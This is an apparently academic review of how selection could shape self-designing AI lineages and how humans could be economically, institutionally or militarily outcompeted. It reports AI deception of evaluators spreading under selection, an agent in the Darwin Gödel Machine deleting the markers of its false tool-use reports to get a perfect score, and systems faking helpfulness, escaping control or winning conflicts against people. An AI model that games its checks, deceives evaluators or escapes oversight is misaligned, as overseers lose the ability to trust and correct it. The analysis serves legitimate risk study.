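The mathematical theory of evolution mostly assumes small, random mutations that later mutations can undo. An AI system that designs its own successor could change almost everything in one generation. Harris therefore models AI evolution as an endless tree in which each program designs new ones and no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n. People control only the fitness f_m, the computing resources they give to the descendants of program m. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the next generation contains

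y_n(t+1) = Σ Q_nm × f_m × y_m(t)

of program n, where the sum covers every program m.

Harris first shows that fitness does not have to rise. Selection acts only on the designs that programs produce, so fitness can fall towards zero if each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself and no other lineage exists.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the very long run. Suppose one program's lineage triples in the first generation and then grows by only 10% per generation, while another's grows by 50% every generation. The first lineage is larger for three generations, so a developer who compared only the current models would favor it, but after ten generations the second is about eight times as large. If two competing lineages have definite exponents that differ,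 the one with the higher exponent takes over.

Harris adds a condition called η-locking to guarantee that fitness rises. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness approaches the highest value programs can reach, f*, and nearly all programs end up with fitness close to f*.

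The proof sets a threshold slightly below f* and compares the locked copies above it with all other programs. The locked copies never change, and they multiply by more than the threshold in every generation. Programs at or below the threshold multiply by no more than that amount. Unlocked programs above it lose at least a fraction η of their descendants to the locked group in each generation, so if the threshold is close enough to f*, their remaining growth also falls below it. The locked group therefore outgrows everything else, however close to f* the threshold is. The proof fails if fitness has no upper bound, because programs of ever greater fitness can keep overtaking the locked copies, even while producing many useless descendants.

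High fitness is good for people only if they give resources to the right systems. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts, real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and programs pass on the two parts independently. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, fitness can reach its maximum of 13 only when both parts are at their maximum, so under η-locking both approach their maximum. Even a small reward for deception therefore eventually produces as much deception as the programs can achieve.

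Harris's model bears directly on Boudry's argument because people control all reproduction in it. The programs are fully domesticated, yet deception still spreads because the breeders cannot distinguish it from capability. If evaluators sometimes detected deception and withheld resources, deception could lower fitness, and selection would then work against it. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs might still exploit flaws in the task, but selection would no longer favour the ability to fool people in particular.

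Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a great deal. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances, merge their code or respond to what people do. Real AI systems also may not satisfy η-locking, although a developer who keeps successful old models in use comes close to it.

### Selection, learning and directed search

Harris's theorems do not predict how many generations any of this would take. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. In their model, each generation faces one of two conditions, the first of which occurs with probability p. Every individual chooses one of two actions. Those whose action suits the condition leave m offspring, and the others leave none. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses the first action, its expected growth, in logarithms, is:

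growth = ln m + p × ln f + (1−p) × ln(1−f)

A lineage grows fastest when it divides its members between the two actions in proportion to the probabilities of the conditions that favor them. If all its members chose the action suited to the more likely condition, the lineage would die out the first time the other condition occurred. Lo and Zhao measure how poorly a population fits its environment by how far its growth falls below this maximum.

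At the start of the example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new ideal way, and the rest still follow the old ideal. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, so the population adapts only as the better lineage outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, which closes 10% of the remaining gap to the new ideal in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, an AI system first generates one or more variants of itself. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

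| Kind of evolution | Average generations until the lost growth falls to 1% of its initial value |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Lo and Zhao prove that this order always holds in the long run if learning closes the gap fast enough, which in the example is more than 7.8% per generation. Darwinian evolution is delayed mostly because the better lineage is rare. If no such individuals existed at the start, it could not adapt at all, because the model has no mutation. With learning, adaptation does not depend on having these individuals. Extra variants always help, but by less and less, because the best one can never close more than half of the gap.

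These speeds depend on the generous assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best one. Lo and Zhao therefore also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The AI lineage then approaches that target just as quickly, and generating more variants only speeds this up. Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage with the ideal behaviour still grows faster, but the correction can be extremely slow. If the ideal is 0.6 and the evaluator aims for 0.55, the better lineage outgrows the other by only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population, or about 35 years if each generation lasted a week.

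Lo and Zhao describe a real case of such an error. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that showed when it had falsely reported using a tool. The agent still had the fault, but the evaluator could no longer detect it.

These results support one of Boudry and Friederich's claims, that natural selection contributes little to how fast machines adapt once they learn and search deliberately. This makes their development less Darwinian but not safer, because its direction then depends on the evaluator, and a mistaken evaluator can misdirect them much faster than blind selection could.

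### What could halt selection

Selection needs new variation, so exact copying would eventually end it. Computers can already copy files with almost no errors, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without mutating. Selection would continue among the existing variants until only the fittest remained. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so the rise stops when every system has the same fitness. But a developer who made only exact copies would also stop improving its products, which is hard to sustain while rivals keep improving theirs. Requiring exact copying for only some systems could even strengthen selection. In Harris's model, exact copies drive fitness to its maximum because they preserve every gain.

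Developers could instead protect only their systems' goals and let other traits vary. Selection might then favour cheaper or more capable systems without making them greedier. However, developers cannot yet reliably check that a successor has kept its predecessor's goals, and protecting the goals would also preserve any mistakes in them. The protection would also have to cover nearly every lineage. If 1% of systems lacked it and their drifting goals gave them a 10% advantage per generation, they would make up about half the population after 48 generations.

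The third possibility is a single authority over reproduction. Hendrycks thinks that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends. Müller and colleagues recommend centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reporting their recommendations, describes as "absolute and complete". Hutter warns that a government able to stop every violator might have to limit privacy and individual freedom severely. Selection would continue under such an authority, which would act as the breeder for everyone, so its mistakes would spread everywhere too. If its control were incomplete, the systems best at avoiding it would leave the most copies.

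Boudry considers the danger remote but supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly over time. This comparison is reassuring only for machines that need people, because a parasite that can live without its host is not harmed by the host's death.

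## How humans could be outcompeted

AI systems still need people to build chips, run power stations and pay for their services. If that need disappeared, people could lose their jobs, their use of land and energy, or their governments' dependence on them, all without any machine acting against them. They could also be defeated in a war against AI systems.

### Wages

Someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still have useful work to do, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a person and an AI system can both analyse company accounts and write lesson plans.

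| | Analyses per hour | Lesson plans per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 |
| AI system | 20 | 4 |

In the time each takes to write a lesson plan, the AI system could do five analyses and the person only one. The person should therefore write the lesson plans, even though the AI system writes them four times as fast.

Now suppose an hour of the AI system's compute costs $2. Each of its lesson plans then costs 50 cents, so a school has no reason to pay a person more than 50 cents for the hour they take to write one. The person still does best by writing lesson plans, because an hour of analysis would earn only 10 cents. If compute falls to 20 cents an hour, the wage for writing lesson plans falls to 5 cents. The person's comparative advantage is unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on.

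Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that AI agents are better described as a technology for turning compute into cognitive work than as copies that cost almost nothing to make and so drive wages to zero. Replacing a person uses compute that could have done something else. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* uses this point to argue that people can keep well-paid jobs however good AI gets, but only as long as chips, or the energy and land for data centres, stay scarce enough. In its example, a person could earn $50 for a lesson plan if other uses pushed the price of compute to $200 an hour.

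Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing. AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science. People may still do some other work, perhaps hospitality and live performance, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If there is enough compute to replace every worker ten times over, workers receive at most one-eleventh of all income.

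Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least that much in a competitive market. The proof assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, but workers who withdrew would also need land, energy and machines.

Wages can collapse in an economic model that includes the machines people worked with before AI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and investment, which makes the remaining human work scarcer and better paid. With the paper's settings, wages eventually grow if some tasks always remain for people.

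| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 20% | none, after a collapse |

If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, automation eventually reaches it, and wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where automating every task people can do takes 20 years, wages collapse before the last task is automated. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three.

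According to their equations, if full automation arrived overnight, wages would fall from about 1.40 units to 0.50, and income from capital would rise from 0.73 to 2.30. Total income would be 31% higher, but a worker who owned no capital would lose almost two-thirds of their income.

This supports the reply that people can live on what they own. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (*Life after work*, 2025) expect wages to collapse but think most people will probably become much better off, because they also earn income from investments. People who own little would need a transfer. In the overnight case, a 39% tax on capital income would replace all lost wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

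Demand for human work might also persist. Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, and Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs would let wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AI produces and take responsibility for it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that labour keeps part of its share of income if automating physical work takes enough compute. Labour would keep that part indefinitely only if compute stopped growing or some physical work were impossible to replicate.

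Forecasts for the next few years show nothing close to a collapse. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, economic output is 32% higher by 2030. Wages for cognitive work in that case are 11.5% below what they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster.

### Land, energy and materials

Whether someone can live on 50 cents an hour depends on prices. AI would make many goods cheaper, but growing food takes land. Suppose one person's food takes a fifth of a hectare, and a hectare rents for $2,000 a year. That person's land costs $400 a year, and working 2,000 hours at 50 cents an hour earns them $1,000. If operators of solar farms or data centres can pay $20,000 a year for the same hectare, the land for one person's food would cost $4,000 a year, four times that person's wages. Wages would then be below subsistence, the minimum needed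 to stay alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that full automation could push them that low.

A resource in fixed supply hurts wages even when automation is slow. Korinek and Suh model an economy where such a resource, for example minerals, earns a tenth of all income and automation takes over only 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. In their model, wages peak after about ten years, and human labour is no longer scarce after 25 years.

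Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and rents together would still rise because people own land as well as their labour. This increase would help people who own a fifth of a hectare, but not tenants.

Biologists call the displacement of one species by another that uses the same resource competitive exclusion. The standard equations, by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, can be written for a population of humans, H, and one of machines, M:

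dH/dt = g_H × H × (1 − (H + a × M) / S_H)

dM/dt = g_M × M × (1 − (M + b × H) / S_M)

S_H and S_M are the sizes each population would reach alone, and g_H and g_M are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. Each machine takes up the room of a people, and each person takes up the room of b machines. The two can coexist stably if both of these hold:

a × S_M < S_H

b × S_H < S_M

The first condition means that a small human population can still grow when machines are as numerous as their environment can support. The second means the same with the roles reversed.

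Suppose the human population would level off at 10 billion without machines, the machine population would level off at 100 billion without people, and each person takes up as much room as two machines. If each machine takes up as much room as 0.05 people, both conditions hold, and the populations settle at about 5.6 billion people and 89 billion machines. If each machine instead takes up as much room as 0.12 people, the first condition fails and the human population falls to zero.

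When both populations live on a single shared resource, b equals 1/a and the two conditions for coexistence contradict each other, so one population always displaces the other. Coexistence requires each to rely partly on something the other doesn't use. The growth rates don't appear in the conditions, so an industry that builds itself quickly would bring the outcome sooner without changing it.

People and machines both need energy and metals, but people also need soil, fresh water and air, while machines could operate in deserts or in orbit. The equations assume that populations grow until resources run out, which populations in rich countries no longer do, and they leave out property and law.

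Laws could reserve some resources for people. If half of the resources people need were off limits to machines, about 5 billion people could live on them in the example, however many machines there were. But the reserve becomes more expensive to maintain as machines become more productive. Keeping a hectare for crops when it could earn $20,000 costs society $18,000 a year, and a country that pays this could fall behind one that doesn't.

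### Institutions that stop needing people

Taxing capital and reserving land both depend on governments continuing to protect people who contribute little to the economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments would. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need human work to function.

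In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies serve people because people have money, which they get mainly by working. If AI does the work instead, people lose their main source of income and companies have less reason to serve them. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose ground to those that hand decisions to AI, so a manager who sees the danger can do little to avoid it.

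States depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not face that check, and could detect and stop a revolt before it began.

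Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them. But an ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would no longer depend on human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now easily adopt the same personality.

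They also think that using one institution to repair another can backfire. If the state supports everyone out of AI profits, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The tax that replaced wages in the overnight case would have this effect. None of this requires an AI system to disobey, since each could follow its instructions while institutions as a whole gradually stopped serving human interests.

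Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, but people usually organise against changes that threaten them. People also react to what they expect. A rumour can cause a bank run that ruins a sound bank, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

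The possibility that people will resist is a good objection to any forecast of smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues answer that resistance loses its force as strikes stop hurting employers and armies stop needing recruits. Together, the two arguments imply that resistance is most likely to work early, while institutions still need the people resisting.

### Open conflict

In a war between people and machines, better planning would help most with choosing when and where to fight, coordinating many actions at once, and deceiving or dividing the other side. Computer networks are the clearest case because attacking them requires little physical material. Chan and colleagues think a small military lead there could become decisive.

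Planning can't replace weapons, fuel or factories. In a 1916 model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each side destroys the other's units at a rate proportional to its own numbers. Fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so a force outnumbered ten to one needs units a hundred times as effective to fight on equal terms. Good planners would avoid such a battle, but they can't always do so. Chan and colleagues point out that even very capable AI systems would have to wait for experiments and for supplies of specialised materials.

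Some attacks avoid this limit. A virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines much more than it speeds up vaccination.

Machines that relied on human-run power stations and chip factories could win a war against humans and then stop working for lack of power and new chips. Conflict therefore becomes more dangerous once robots can maintain and expand industry themselves. Until then, machines with conflicting goals would have more to gain by staying useful to people.

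### AI that does what people want

People might also have AI systems of their own to defend them. More generally, an AI system that does what people want would not compete with them. It would earn money for them and leave farmland alone if they asked it to. This reply applies to all four routes, but it assumes Good's condition that the machine is docile. The reply is a reason to care about control, but great intelligence does not guarantee docility, so people may not have that control.

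Docility also has to cover more than Good's remark suggests, because he considered one machine and treated people as a single group. A system that obeys only its owner can still take everyone else's job, and a million obedient systems working for competing owners could produce the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Docility also has to last through many generations of copies and successors, while selection may favour systems that devote fewer resources to helping people.

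### When selection favours helpful AI

Lo and Zhao's coexistence model shows how selection could keep AI helpful even if nobody can guarantee docility. Each AI lineage divides its activity between helping people and copying itself. Helping reduces the number of copies a system leaves by a fraction c. In each generation, a failure such as a fault in shared weights hits the whole lineage at once with probability p, and people then try to restore the helpful systems. Helping people therefore leaves a lineage with slightly fewer copies in normal times but gives it a better chance of recovering after a disaster.

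If restoration is all that people offer, selection favours the following share of helpful activity, or none if the result is negative:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

People restore a helpful system with probability s, which measures their accuracy, and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The variable h is the lineage's own capacity to recover, as a fraction of what people can provide. The table uses a failure probability of 2% and a cost of helping of 10%.

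| People's accuracy | AI's own recovery capacity, relative to people's | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 0 |

Rewards in normal times are far more effective than repairs after failures. With 90% accuracy, a reward worth an eighth of what a system normally earns is enough for selection to favour complete helpfulness. Such rewards are closer to the present situation, in which customers pay for systems they find useful.

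The arrangement in which AI lineages help people and people repair them can break down in several ways. Lineages may become able to recover by themselves, and if investing in their own recovery protects them with fewer resources than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from favoring help to favoring self-recovery. The AI population can also grow until a fixed amount of human repair work is spread too thinly to matter. And people may leave the checking to others, unless those who do it gain something extra and enough people already take part.

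Punishment favors genuine helpfulness only if it is neither too light nor too severe. In one example, helping reduces a system's number of copies by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15% and escaping control reduces it by 20%. Evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. Genuine helpfulness wins if systems that people judge selfish lose between about 12% and 56% of their copies. Lighter punishment lets selfish systems win. If punishment is heavier, honest systems lose so many copies to evaluators' mistakes that systems faking helpfulness win instead.

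The gains can also disappear once people no longer control which systems multiply. If people then restore systems indiscriminately, helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, fully helpful lineages shrink by about 92% relative to selfish ones over that human generation.

Even if some AI activity always remains helpful to people, it may be too little to sustain the human population. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people needed 32% of AI activity to be helpful. Although every run began in the same state, people came out ahead within ten human generations in only 52% of them. Early AI failures helped people by giving their population time to grow and offer more repairs before machines became too numerous. When AI could not recover without people, the human population never shrank to zero, because fewer people meant fewer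 repaired machines. In this model, Butler's hope therefore depends on AI needing people to recover, though the model's thresholds can't be used as forecasts.

### Surpassed, marginalised or extinct

Machines surpass people at an activity when they do it better. They have played chess better than people since the 1990s, and people still play. Surpassing people at everything would require an intelligence explosion, or slower progress to the same level, but being surpassed would not by itself take anything away from people.

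People become marginal when their work and consent no longer affect what happens. This requires machines that are capable, cheap and numerous, and institutions that let them take over. People could lose their influence and still be rich, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people can no longer meet their basic needs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining influence, so a country that hands decisions to AI but can still take them back is not permanently disempowered.

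Extinction requires much more, because people live in many places and under very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. If a disaster had a 99% chance of destroying each of a thousand isolated communities, independently of the others, the chance that it destroyed them all would be about 0.004%. Those chances would be far from independent if an opponent searched for survivors, but it would need a reason to spend resources on people who no longer stood in its way. Machines that slowly took over farmland and fresh water everywhere could reach every community without such a reason.
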